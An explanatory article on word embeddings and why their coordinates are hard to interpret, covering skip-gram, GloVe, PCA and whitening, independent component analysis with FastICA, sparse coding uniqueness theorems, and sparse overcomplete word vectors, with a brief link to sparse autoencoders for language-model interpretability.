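# Sparse coding and independent component analysis of word embeddings

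## What is a word embedding, and why are its dimensions hard to read?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, typically 300, that represents a word. A computer learns these numbers from the words that occur near that word in a large body of text, so words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. Embeddings became a standard tool for processing language in the 2010s, but their individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, the 17th number for "motorbike" might be 0.31 without corresponding to any fact about motorbikes.

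From about 2010, researchers used two methods to find interpretable directions in the embedding space. Sparse coding represents each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) computes coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. In the 2020s, researchers returned to similar ideas to try to interpret the internal states of large language models.

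### Learning vectors from neighbours

Many older language-processing systems treated words as entries in a numbered list, and the numbers did not show which words had similar meanings. Embeddings address this by using the distributional hypothesis from linguistics, which holds that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

The best-known way to turn contexts into vectors is the skip-gram model, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced at Google and which the software package word2vec made popular. The model gives every word two vectors. One, call it u, represents the word when it stands at the centre of attention. The other, v, represents the same word when it turns up as somebody else's neighbour. Training moves through the text one word at a time and uses the centre word to predict the words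 within a few places on either side. The prediction depends on the dot product u·v, which multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

p(neighbour | word) = exp(u·v) / (sum of exp(u·v′) over the whole vocabulary)

The sum in the denominator takes a lot of computation because a vocabulary can contain millions of words. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) therefore replaced the prediction with an easier task, negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the computer draws a few random words, then adjusts the vectors so that u·v is high for the real pair and low for pairs made with the random words. One of their vocabularies had 692,000 words. At 300 dimensions, a table with one row for each word contains more than 200 million numbers.

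Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from counts instead. Their example is "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (words, roughly), "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio is close to one. Ratios of this kind separate the relevant words from the irrelevant ones, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. So GloVe fits dot products to log counts. If X is the number of times one word occurs near another, training minimises the sum, over all pairs of words, of

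f(X) · (u·v + b + c − log X)²

Here b and c are single numbers, one for each word of the pair, and f is a weight that keeps rare pairs from counting too much. Each word's published vector is the sum of its u and v.

A third package, fastText, keeps the skip-gram objective but builds each word's vector from the vectors of its parts. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) gave a vector to every sequence of three to six letters and represented each word as the sum of the vectors for its sequences, plus one for the whole word. fastText can therefore produce a vector for a word that never occurred in the training text.

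Researchers usually compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By this measure, "France" is close to "Italy". Vector arithmetic also works to some extent. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

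### Why the coordinates mean nothing

One way to check whether a single coordinate has a recognizable meaning is to sort the vocabulary by that coordinate and read the words at the top. *Compressing Word Embeddings* (2015) prints such lists for the seven GloVe coordinates on which "motorbike" has its largest weights. One list begins "passerine, 1975-79, rennae, fyrstenberg" and another "bancboston, oshiomhole, 30-sept, holmer". Only one of the seven lists has a visible theme, which is propellers.

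The trouble starts with the training objective. In both word2vec and GloVe the vectors enter the objective only through the dot products u·v. Take any invertible matrix M, that is, any linear transformation that one can undo. Multiply every word vector by the transpose of M and every context vector by the inverse of M. Then

(Mᵀu)·(M⁻¹v) = uᵀMM⁻¹v = u·v

Every dot product and the value of the objective stay the same, so the new vectors are exactly as good a solution as the old ones.

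Two solutions can score equally well on the training objective and still look very different. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, give an example with three words, whose vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The first two are at right angles, as unrelated words should be. One permissible choice of M turns the three vectors into (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). The first two now have a cosine of 0.99, which would normally mark them as near-synonyms.

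In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) calculated how much freedom this leaves. In d dimensions the matrix M has d² free entries, so a 300-dimensional embedding can change in 90,000 directions without making the training objective worse. Rotations and uniform rescaling, which preserve every cosine, account for 44,851 of these directions. The other 45,149 change the cosines. They concluded that when one embedding beats another on a test of word similarity, part of the gap may come from which solution training happened to reach.

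Mu and colleagues removed the distortion of cosines by adding a penalty on the squared size of the vectors. They proved that the best solutions then differ only by rotations and reflections, which leave cosines unchanged. The coordinates are still hard to read, because rotation mixes them. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If the whole space rotates with it, every word keeps its neighbours, but whatever was on one coordinate is now spread over two. In 300 dimensions, a typical rotation spreads it over all 300. The rotation that training produces depends on the vectors' starting values, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) points out, and word2vec sets these at random.

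Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, removed the rotations by fixing the context vectors of as many words as there are dimensions before estimating the rest. They proved that this leaves only one solution. But the fixed words can be any set, and their vectors can take any linearly independent values, so the coordinates are unique only because of an arbitrary choice and are no easier to read than before.

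The argument has a small gap because it covers only the training objective, and some training procedures treat the coordinate axes as special. GloVe's optimiser, AdaGrad, adapts its step size separately for each coordinate, so the axes are not perfectly interchangeable in practice. This may explain an occasional readable coordinate like the one about propellers, but the other six were still hard to read.

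The space may still have meaningful directions, but nothing in training makes them line up with the coordinates. Finding them requires a criterion that the training objective cannot provide.

### One vector, several meanings

Word embeddings are also hard to read because many words have several senses, a property linguists call polysemy. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) give the example of "tie", which can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Word2vec and GloVe have one row for "tie", so the same 300 numbers have to represent its use for both neckties and football results.

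Embeddings of this kind are static, meaning that a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. A contextual embedding gives each occurrence its own vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences, one about a dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. A static embedding has the same vector for "dog" in both. In language models such as ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, which appeared in 2018 and 2019, the vector depends on the surrounding text, so the two occurrences get different vectors. The input layer of these models still ignores context, and later layers mix in information from the other words.

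Even a word with a single sense tends to combine several attributes. For example, a Ferrari is both a car and Italian. A readable account of a word vector should allow for multiple senses and for multiple attributes within a sense.

### A word vector as a sum of atoms

Sparse coding and ICA share a simple model of how such mixtures arise. It says that a vector x is a weighted sum of fixed directions, plus an error:

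x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + error

Each direction d is called an atom, and the m atoms together form the dictionary. All words share the same dictionary, but each word has its own weights, or coefficients, a₁ to aₘ. Ideally, each atom stands for something a person can name, so that a word's coefficients serve as a short description of the word.

A toy example in three dimensions shows how the pieces fit. Let the dictionary contain an atom for cars, (1, 0, 0), one for Italian things, (0, 1, 0), and one for clothing, (0, 0, 1). The description of "ferrari" as roughly cars plus Italian comes from *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), though the numbers here are invented:

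ferrari = 0.9 · cars + 0.5 · Italian = (0.9, 0.5, 0)

This dictionary is complete, meaning that it has as many atoms as the space has dimensions and no atom is a combination of the others. Every vector therefore has exactly one set of coefficients, which reproduces it without error. The atoms of a complete dictionary are a new set of coordinate axes, and ICA finds a dictionary of this kind.

Now suppose that the vector for "tie" is (0.4, 0.2, 1.2). With the three atoms above, the only possible reading is 1.2 parts clothing, 0.4 parts cars and 0.2 parts Italian. The clothing makes sense and the cars do not. Add a fourth atom for sport, pointing along (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and a better reading appears:

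tie = 0.8 · clothing + 0.6 · sport

The dictionary is now overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the space has dimensions. This is attractive because there is no reason a language should have exactly as many topics worth telling apart as the space has dimensions. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used 3,000 atoms for 300-dimensional vectors in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*.

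Because this dictionary is overcomplete, with four atoms in three dimensions, every vector has infinitely many exact readings. The vector for "ferrari" also equals 0.5 cars plus 0.3 Italian minus 0.4 clothing plus 0.6 sport. The first reading is preferable because it needs only two atoms instead of four. In a dictionary of thousands of atoms, the same preference leads to sparse readings, in which most of the coefficients are zero. Sparse coding builds this preference into the search. In the version of Arora and colleagues, the computer looks for the dictionary that gives the smallest total squared error when each word may use at most k atoms, with k much smaller than m.

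The vector for "tie" alone could be split into senses in any number of ways. Searching the whole vocabulary at once limits the choice, because the dictionary has far fewer atoms than the vocabulary has words, and words must therefore share atoms. An atom that represents the clothing sense of "tie" must also help represent "shoe" and "jacket".

The model also avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates. Multiplying every word vector by a matrix M changes the atoms d₁, d₂, … to Md₁, Md₂, … but leaves the coefficients the same. A rotation, for example, changes all 300 coordinates of "ferrari" but not its description as "0.9 cars plus 0.5 Italian". So it makes sense to look for meaning in the coefficients even though the coordinates have none. A transformation that stretches the space can still change which dictionary has the smallest error, since it changes how much each error counts. Whether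 a computer can recover the right atoms depends on the data.

### The same model inside language models

An activation is the vector that a neural network computes at a given layer for a given token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the name superposition to storing more features than a space has dimensions, with each feature as a direction. These directions have to overlap, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns an overcomplete dictionary for activations and an encoder that computes the sparse code in one pass. The encoder turns an activation h into z = f(Wh + b), where f is a simple nonlinear function and z is a long list of coefficients, nearly all zero. A second matrix, whose columns are the dictionary's atoms,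 turns z back into an approximation of h. The language model stays frozen throughout (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

Language model researchers want readable directions for much the same reason that word vector researchers did. A single neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation, tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so interpreting a model one neuron at a time doesn't work. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress the value of a method that can find concepts nobody had thought to look for, for instance when auditing a model for hidden biases.

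Safety is a more ambitious motive. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the dream of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would let us guarantee that the model will not deceive people or do anything else dangerous. The guarantee would also require the listed features to be the ones the model really uses, not just those of one dictionary among many that fit the activations equally well.

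## Why is variance not enough to find the meaningful directions?

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions in an embedding space by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It finds the directions along which the words of a vocabulary differ most. For most data it gives a single answer, but that answer may have little to do with how the data arose.

### Principal components and whitening

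First subtract the average word vector from every word vector, so that the mean is zero. The covariance matrix of the centred vectors x is

C = E[xxᵀ]

where E[ ] stands for the average over all words. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate. The entry in row i and column j, the covariance, measures how far coordinates i and j rise and fall together, and if it is zero the two are uncorrelated. PCA factors the matrix as C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each of them. The first principal direction has the largest variance of all directions, the second has the largest among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

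*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), the standard tutorial on ICA, includes a small example of this problem. It mixes two independent sources s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1, into x = s₁ · (2, 2) + s₂ · (3, 1). The two directions that generate the data lie at 45 and 18 degrees. The covariance matrix has the rows (13, 7) and (7, 5), and its principal directions lie at 30 degrees, between the two generating directions, and at 120 degrees, close to neither. PCA cannot find both generating directions because principal directions are always perpendicular and these two are only 27 degrees apart.

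Whitening goes one step further than PCA and makes the cloud of words equally wide in every direction:

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀx

The matrix Uᵀ switches to principal coordinates, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each of them by its standard deviation. The covariance matrix of z is then the identity matrix I, so every coordinate has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated.

This takes care of the stretching, but a rotation remains. Let Q be any rotation or reflection, that is, any matrix with QQᵀ = I. Then

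E[(Qz)(Qz)ᵀ] = Q E[zzᵀ] Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

Any rotation of whitened data is therefore also white. Hyvärinen and Oja whiten with UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which differs from the formula above by the rotation U, but the covariance of the whitened data is the same for both versions. The columns of the mixing matrix are the directions that generate the data, and *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) states that the covariance determines this matrix only up to an orthogonal matrix.

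Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half the problem. In 300 dimensions, the covariance determines 45,150 of the 90,000 numbers needed to specify a general matrix. It does not determine the rest, which are the angles of a rotation.

### Two sparse sources

To see what the covariance misses, take two independent sources that are each zero for 95% of words and nonzero for the other p = 5%. They could stand for a "cars" attribute and an "Italian" attribute, which most words lack. When a source is nonzero, it equals +1/√p or −1/√p, about ±4.47, with equal probability. Each source has mean zero and variance p · (1/p) = 1, so the pair (s₁, s₂) is already white.

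Excess kurtosis compares the fourth moment of a variable with that of a Gaussian variable of the same variance:

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian and positive for most distributions with heavy tails. For each source, E[s⁴] = p · (1/p²) = 1/p, so the excess kurtosis is 1/p − 3, which is 17 for p = 0.05.

Now measure the data along a direction at angle t, so that y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t. The variance is cos² t + sin² t = 1 at every angle. Kurtosis follows a different rule. For independent variables it adds up, and multiplying a variable by a number a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴. Hence

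kurt(y) = 17(cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t)

| Angle t | Variance | Covariance with the perpendicular coordinate | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 15° | 1 | 0 | 14.9 |
| 30° | 1 | 0 | 10.6 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |

At 45 degrees the kurtosis has halved, while the covariance is unchanged, because nearly twice as many words have nonzero values of y but those values are usually smaller. Along a true axis, 5% of words have a nonzero value, of size 4.47. At 45 degrees, 9.6% do, and the usual size is 3.16. The variance is the same in both directions.

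The rotated coordinates are also uncorrelated, but they are not independent. When exactly one source is nonzero, both coordinates at 45 degrees equal ±3.16, so a word with a large value on one almost always has a large value on the other. The product of their squares averages 9.5, but it would average 1 if the coordinates were independent with variance one.

The effect is stronger with more sources. An equal mixture of 300 such sources has an excess kurtosis of 17/300, or about 0.06, and is hard to tell from a Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Since mixing makes variables more Gaussian, ICA treats the least Gaussian directions as the best candidates for the unmixed sources. In the example, cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t reaches its maximum of 1 only when one of the two terms is zero, which is exactly when y is a source or its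 negative.

### When kurtosis is the wrong statistic

The value 1/p − 3 falls as a source becomes less sparse, reaching zero at p = 1/3. The formula for kurt(y) then gives zero at every angle, so a search guided by kurtosis can't distinguish one direction from another, even though the sources take only three values and are far from Gaussian.

A different statistic can still find the sources that kurtosis missed. It compares the average of G(y), where G is a chosen function called a contrast function, with the same average for a Gaussian of variance one. For G(y) = log cosh y, the Gaussian average is 0.375. At p = 1/3, the average is 0.371 at 45 degrees and 0.357 along a true axis. The gap from the Gaussian value is larger along the true axis, so maximising the gap finds the sources.

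Hyvärinen and Oja regard non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis as very rare. Their more practical objection to kurtosis is that a few outliers can dominate it. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a single word 30 standard deviations out adds 30⁴/50,000 ≈ 16 to the kurtosis, nearly as much as a real axis has in the example above. Log cosh grows only linearly for large values, so the same word adds about 0.0006 to its average.

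Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can supply a contrast function. But no single contrast function works for every distribution, because its average will always be the same for some non-Gaussian variable as for a Gaussian. Negentropy, the entropy of a Gaussian minus the entropy of a variable y with the same variance, avoids this problem because it is zero only if y is Gaussian. However, it requires an estimate of the whole distribution of y, so practical programs use a substitute such as log cosh.

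### The ICA theorem

ICA assumes that the data have the form x = As, where A is an invertible mixing matrix and the entries of s are mutually independent sources. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order. The basic theorem, from the same paper, is that under this model the data determine A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns if at most one source is Gaussian.

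No method can determine the order, scale or sign of the sources from the data alone. Reordering the sources and the columns of A together leaves the product As unchanged, as does doubling a source and halving its column. Fixing the variance of each source at one sets the scale but not the sign, so words about cars may well lie at the negative end of the car axis.

The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) restates it for this purpose. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. If some rotation of the whitened sources also gives independent coordinates, then any source that contributes to two of the new coordinates must be Gaussian. At most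 one source is Gaussian, so every other source contributes to only one coordinate. Because the rotation keeps the directions perpendicular, no two of these sources share a coordinate, and the last source must have the remaining coordinate to itself. The new coordinates are therefore the old ones, possibly in a different order and with some signs flipped.

The argument fails if both sources are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian variables is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Its contour lines are circles, which do not single out any pair of axes.

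### FastICA step by step

Most ICA work on word embeddings uses an algorithm called FastICA, which looks for non-Gaussian directions as follows.

1. Subtract the mean vector from all word vectors.
2. Whiten the centred vectors. At this point one can also drop the principal directions with the least variance, which often reduces noise.
3. Start with a random unit vector w and compute wᵀz, the coordinate along w, for every word. Then replace w by

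   w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

   and divide the result by its length. Here g is the derivative of the contrast function G. For log cosh it is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Repeat until w stops moving, apart from a possible change of sign.
4. For each further component, run the same update, but after every step subtract the part of w that lies along the components already found. This keeps the directions perpendicular, so the search cannot return the same one twice. An alternative version updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular in one operation.

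The first term of the update is a weighted average of the word vectors that gives the most weight to words far out along w. The second term is a correction that makes the iteration converge quickly.

With the two sparse sources and kurtosis as the contrast, the update is simple enough to do by hand. Take G(y) = y⁴/4, so that g(y) = y³. For w = (cos t, sin t), most terms cancel and leave

w⁺ = 17(cos³ t, sin³ t)

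Each step cubes both coordinates of w, so the larger one quickly dominates. A direction that starts at 30 degrees from the true axis moves to 10.9 degrees, then to 0.4 degrees, and then to within a ten-thousandth of a degree. A direction that starts at exactly 45 degrees would never move, but a random start is very unlikely to land there. These figures assume perfect averages, and a real vocabulary is finite, so the estimated axis has some error.

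ICA can return at most d components from d-dimensional data, because the components are mutually perpendicular in whitened space and d dimensions allow only d perpendicular directions. If step 2 of the recipe drops some dimensions, the maximum is lower.

### More atoms than dimensions

ICA is limited to d sources whichever algorithm is used, because it computes them with a matrix, s = Wx. With an overcomplete dictionary, many different values of s produce the same x, and no matrix can recover the correct one from x. Finding it requires a nonlinear procedure and an assumption other than independence.

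The toy dictionary of the previous section shows how sparsity can replace independence as the assumption that identifies the atoms. It has four atoms in three dimensions: cars, Italian, clothing and sport. Suppose that every word uses exactly two of them. Each pair of atoms spans a plane through the origin, so all the words lie on six planes, and with enough words on each plane, one can identify the planes from the data. The cars atom lies on three of them, one each with Italian, clothing and sport. Each of the other atoms also lies on three planes, and no other line does, so the atoms are the four lines where three planes meet.

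This argument doesn't assume statistical independence. Cars may occur with Italian far more often than with clothing, as long as each pair occurs often enough to reveal its plane.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) build their account of neural networks on the same idea in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They argue that sparse coding can separate features in superposition if only a few are active at a time. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, the number of dimensions required when the dictionary is known grows only roughly as k log(m/k), where m is the number of atoms in the dictionary and k is the number that a single vector uses.

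### A unique code is not a unique dictionary

In sparse coding, "unique" can mean that a given vector has only one sparse code for a known dictionary, or that the vectors alone determine the dictionary.

The toy dictionary makes it easy to see the first problem. It gave "ferrari" as 0.9 cars plus 0.5 Italian. Change the 0.5 to 0.45, and the vector also equals 1.35 sport minus 0.9 clothing. Both readings use two atoms, so sparsity cannot choose between them, even though the dictionary is known exactly. (A ban on negative coefficients would rule out the second reading.)

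*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) gives a condition that excludes such cases. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k atoms each. If a vector had two such codes, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and would represent the zero vector. The atoms with those coefficients would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition.

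Any four vectors in three dimensions are linearly dependent, so the toy dictionary has a spark of 4, and only codes with one atom are guaranteed to be unique. In 300 dimensions the spark is at most 301, so uniqueness can be guaranteed for codes with up to 150 atoms per word, and almost every dictionary reaches that limit.

But a result that holds for almost every dictionary may not hold for the one a computer has learned, and computing that dictionary's spark is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Codes with k atoms are unique if (2k − 1)μ < 1.

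This test takes little computation but is very strict. If even one pair of atoms has a cosine of 0.5, the test guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single atom. Even 3,000 atoms spread as evenly as possible over 300 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.055, which limits the guarantee to codes with at most nine atoms. Atoms for related topics in a real dictionary will usually have larger cosines than that. A dictionary that fails the test may still have unique codes.

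### When the data determine the dictionary

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved the first general result about the dictionary itself. Their conditions apply to data without noise:

- The dictionary has a spark greater than 2k, and so does any rival dictionary.
- Each data vector uses exactly k atoms.
- Every possible set of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 data vectors.
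- The coefficients contain no coincidences. Any k + 1 codes that use the same atoms span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes that use different sets of atoms span k + 1 dimensions.

The data then determine the dictionary up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms, the same freedoms as in ICA. But the third condition requires a lot of data. With m atoms, the number of vectors must be k + 1 times the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. Faruqui and colleagues used 3,000 atoms. With that many, the theorem would require 13.5 million words if each word used two atoms, and about 12 quadrillion if each used five. Word embedding vocabularies usually have tens of thousands to a few million entries.

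Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the rival dictionary, which are hard to check for a learning algorithm in practice. They also discuss an experiment in which a random matrix compressed small patches of photographs to half their original dimension. The dictionary that sparse coding learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but the coefficients still matched those from the full patches. Correlating these coefficients with the original images could recover the familiar dictionary of edge-like patterns. As with word vectors, changing the coordinates changes the atoms but can leave the coefficients unchanged.

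*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) weakened the conditions further and allowed for noise. The data no longer have to contain every combination of atoms. A smaller collection of combinations is enough if every atom belongs to the same number of them and the combinations that contain a given atom have no other atom in common.

For example, nine atoms can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with each data vector using the three atoms in one row or one column. These six combinations, out of the 84 possible, are enough to determine the dictionary because each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column. The atoms in any two of the six combinations must also be linearly independent together. This requirement is weaker than the spark condition, so the data can determine a dictionary even when some possible codes are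 ambiguous.

The theorem also covers the realistic case of noisy data and an unknown number of atoms. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. A dictionary with too few atoms cannot fit the data within the allowed error, while one with too many can, but each surplus atom reduces the number of true atoms guaranteed to be recovered. In the grid arrangement, where each atom belongs to two combinations, each surplus atom reduces that number by at most one.

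The theorem still requires more than 168 vectors for each of the six combinations in the grid, and the number rises steeply with the size of the dictionary. These conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, a small fraction of the required data was almost always enough for a key step of the proof to work. So the huge numbers above don't show that a dictionary learned from words is arbitrary, only that these theorems can't rule that out.

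Even a unique dictionary may be hard to find. Sparse dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, and practical algorithms can stop short of the best solution. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, tested sparse autoencoders on 50,000 artificial vectors in eight dimensions, each made from three of 16 random atoms. Although this was more than enough data to determine the dictionary, a standard autoencoder recovered the atoms with an average cosine similarity of only 0.63, compared with 0.97 for one that kept only the three largest coefficients. On the activations of real language models, where nobody knows the true atoms, separate training runs often find different features.

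### Which assumptions suit words?

| | ICA | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most d | Can exceed d |
| Assumption about the coefficients | Mutually independent, at most one Gaussian | At most k nonzero for each word |
| Condition on the directions | Linearly independent | Any 2k atoms linearly independent (sufficient, not necessary) |
| What the data must contain | Enough words to estimate the averages | Enough words for enough different combinations of atoms |
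| How to compute the coefficients | One matrix multiplication | A search for the sparsest code |
| What remains free | Order, sign and scale | Order, sign and scale |

ICA makes the demanding assumption that sources are independent, but it does not require them to be sparse. It can separate sources with flat distributions just as well as sources with heavy tails. Words violate the independence assumption. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) applied ICA to skip-gram vectors and averaged the product of two squared components over the vocabulary. As in the example above, this average would be 1 for independent sources. It was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, and 0.99 for the dishes component and one about statesmen and astronomers.

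If the sources are not independent, Comon's theorem no longer applies. FastICA still returns the directions that look least Gaussian. Statisticians looked for such directions before ICA existed, under the name projection pursuit, because they tend to show structure like clusters. The directions may well be interpretable, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are the true sources. Theorists have looked for weaker assumptions that would still determine the mixing matrix, but *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) notes that assumptions that are too weak leave it undetermined.

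Sparse coding can handle the link between dishes and beer, but it has trouble with an atom that never occurs without another. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for cars and another for racing, and every word that uses the racing atom also uses the cars atom. One could then replace the racing atom with racing plus any multiple of cars and adjust the cars coefficients to match. Every word vector would stay the same, and in general so would the number of atoms per word. Sparsity then determines the plane that contains the two atoms, but not the direction of the racing atom within it.

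## How does sparse coding turn a word vector into readable features?

The theorems in the previous section describe ideal data. Researchers who applied sparse coding to real words judged the result by printing the top words of each dimension and asking people whether they belonged together.

### Factorising the co-occurrence counts

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, did not start from word embeddings at all. Their method, NNSE, takes a table with one row per word, whose entries measure how much more often the word occurs near other words than chance would predict. It looks for the atoms d and coefficients a that minimise the sum, over all rows x, of

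‖x − (a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)

The first term is the squared error. The second is the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. NNSE also forbids negative coefficients and atoms longer than 1. If atoms could be any length, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would lower the penalty without making any code sparser.

The ℓ1 penalty replaces a limit on the number of atoms, which is much harder to optimise. In the toy dictionary of cars, Italian, clothing and sport, the vector for "ferrari" had one reading with two atoms and another with four. The absolute coefficients add up to 1.4 in the first and 1.8 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Of the two equally short readings from the previous section, it favours 0.9 cars plus 0.45 Italian, with a sum of 1.35, over 1.35 sport minus 0.9 clothing, with a sum of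 2.25.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that it doesn't set to zero. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, the best non-negative coefficient is the dot product x·d minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a word whose dot products with three atoms are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.06 gets the coefficients 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The penalty removes the third coefficient, which may have been noise, but makes the other two too small by 0.1.

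The ban on negative coefficients comes partly from psychology. When people list the properties of a thing, they name a few it has and rarely any it lacks. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, give the example of Pittsburgh, which people might describe by its large bridges and erratic weather but not by the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

Non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) gave every word 1,000 coefficients, most of them zero. Faruqui and colleagues credit it with showing that sparsity makes dimensions easier to interpret. In *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024) find that most later methods also use many dimensions, with few nonzero values and no negative ones.

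### From 300 dense numbers to 3,000 sparse ones

Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to finished embeddings, which means that x is now a word vector and nobody needs the original text. Their objective is almost the same as that of NNSE:

‖x − (a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|), summed over all words, plus τ‖D‖²

D is the matrix of all the atoms, and the last term penalizes long atoms instead of setting a strict limit on their length. Gradient descent adjusts the atoms and coefficients together. Ordinary gradient steps rarely make a coefficient exactly zero, so Faruqui and colleagues used a variant that sets a coefficient to zero whenever its average gradient is no larger than λ.

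The basic version allows negative coefficients. A second version replaces each negative coefficient with zero during training. A third version takes the second version's codes and changes every positive coefficient to 1, which gives each word a list of yes-or-no features, like the categories linguists make by hand. It uses this method because finding the best binary code directly is NP-hard and would involve about 100 million variables for 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms.

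Faruqui and colleagues tried dictionaries with 10 or 20 times as many atoms as the vectors had dimensions. They kept the settings that scored best on WS-353, a list of word pairs with human similarity ratings, while making at least 90% of the coefficients zero. For 300-dimensional vectors, this gave 3,000 atoms, with 91% of coefficients zero for GloVe and 92% for skip-gram. A GloVe code therefore has about 270 nonzero coefficients, nearly as many as the 300 numbers it replaces, so any gain in readability must come from what each coefficient means.

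They then compared the codes with the dense vectors on seven tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or what kind of answer a question expects. The sparse codes averaged 75.2 across the tasks and four sets of embeddings, compared with 71.0 for the dense vectors. The binary codes averaged slightly higher, 4.8 points above the dense vectors. A separate test on GloVe used dictionaries from one to 20 times the original size, and the average score rose with dictionary size until it peaked at ten times.

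The gain may come from the codes' extra dimensions rather than from their readability. Six of the seven tasks train a simple classifier with one weight per dimension, so a classifier trained on the codes has ten times as many weights as one trained on the original vectors. A word's code contains no information about the word that its vector lacked, but it rearranges the vector's information in a nonlinear way that such a classifier can use.

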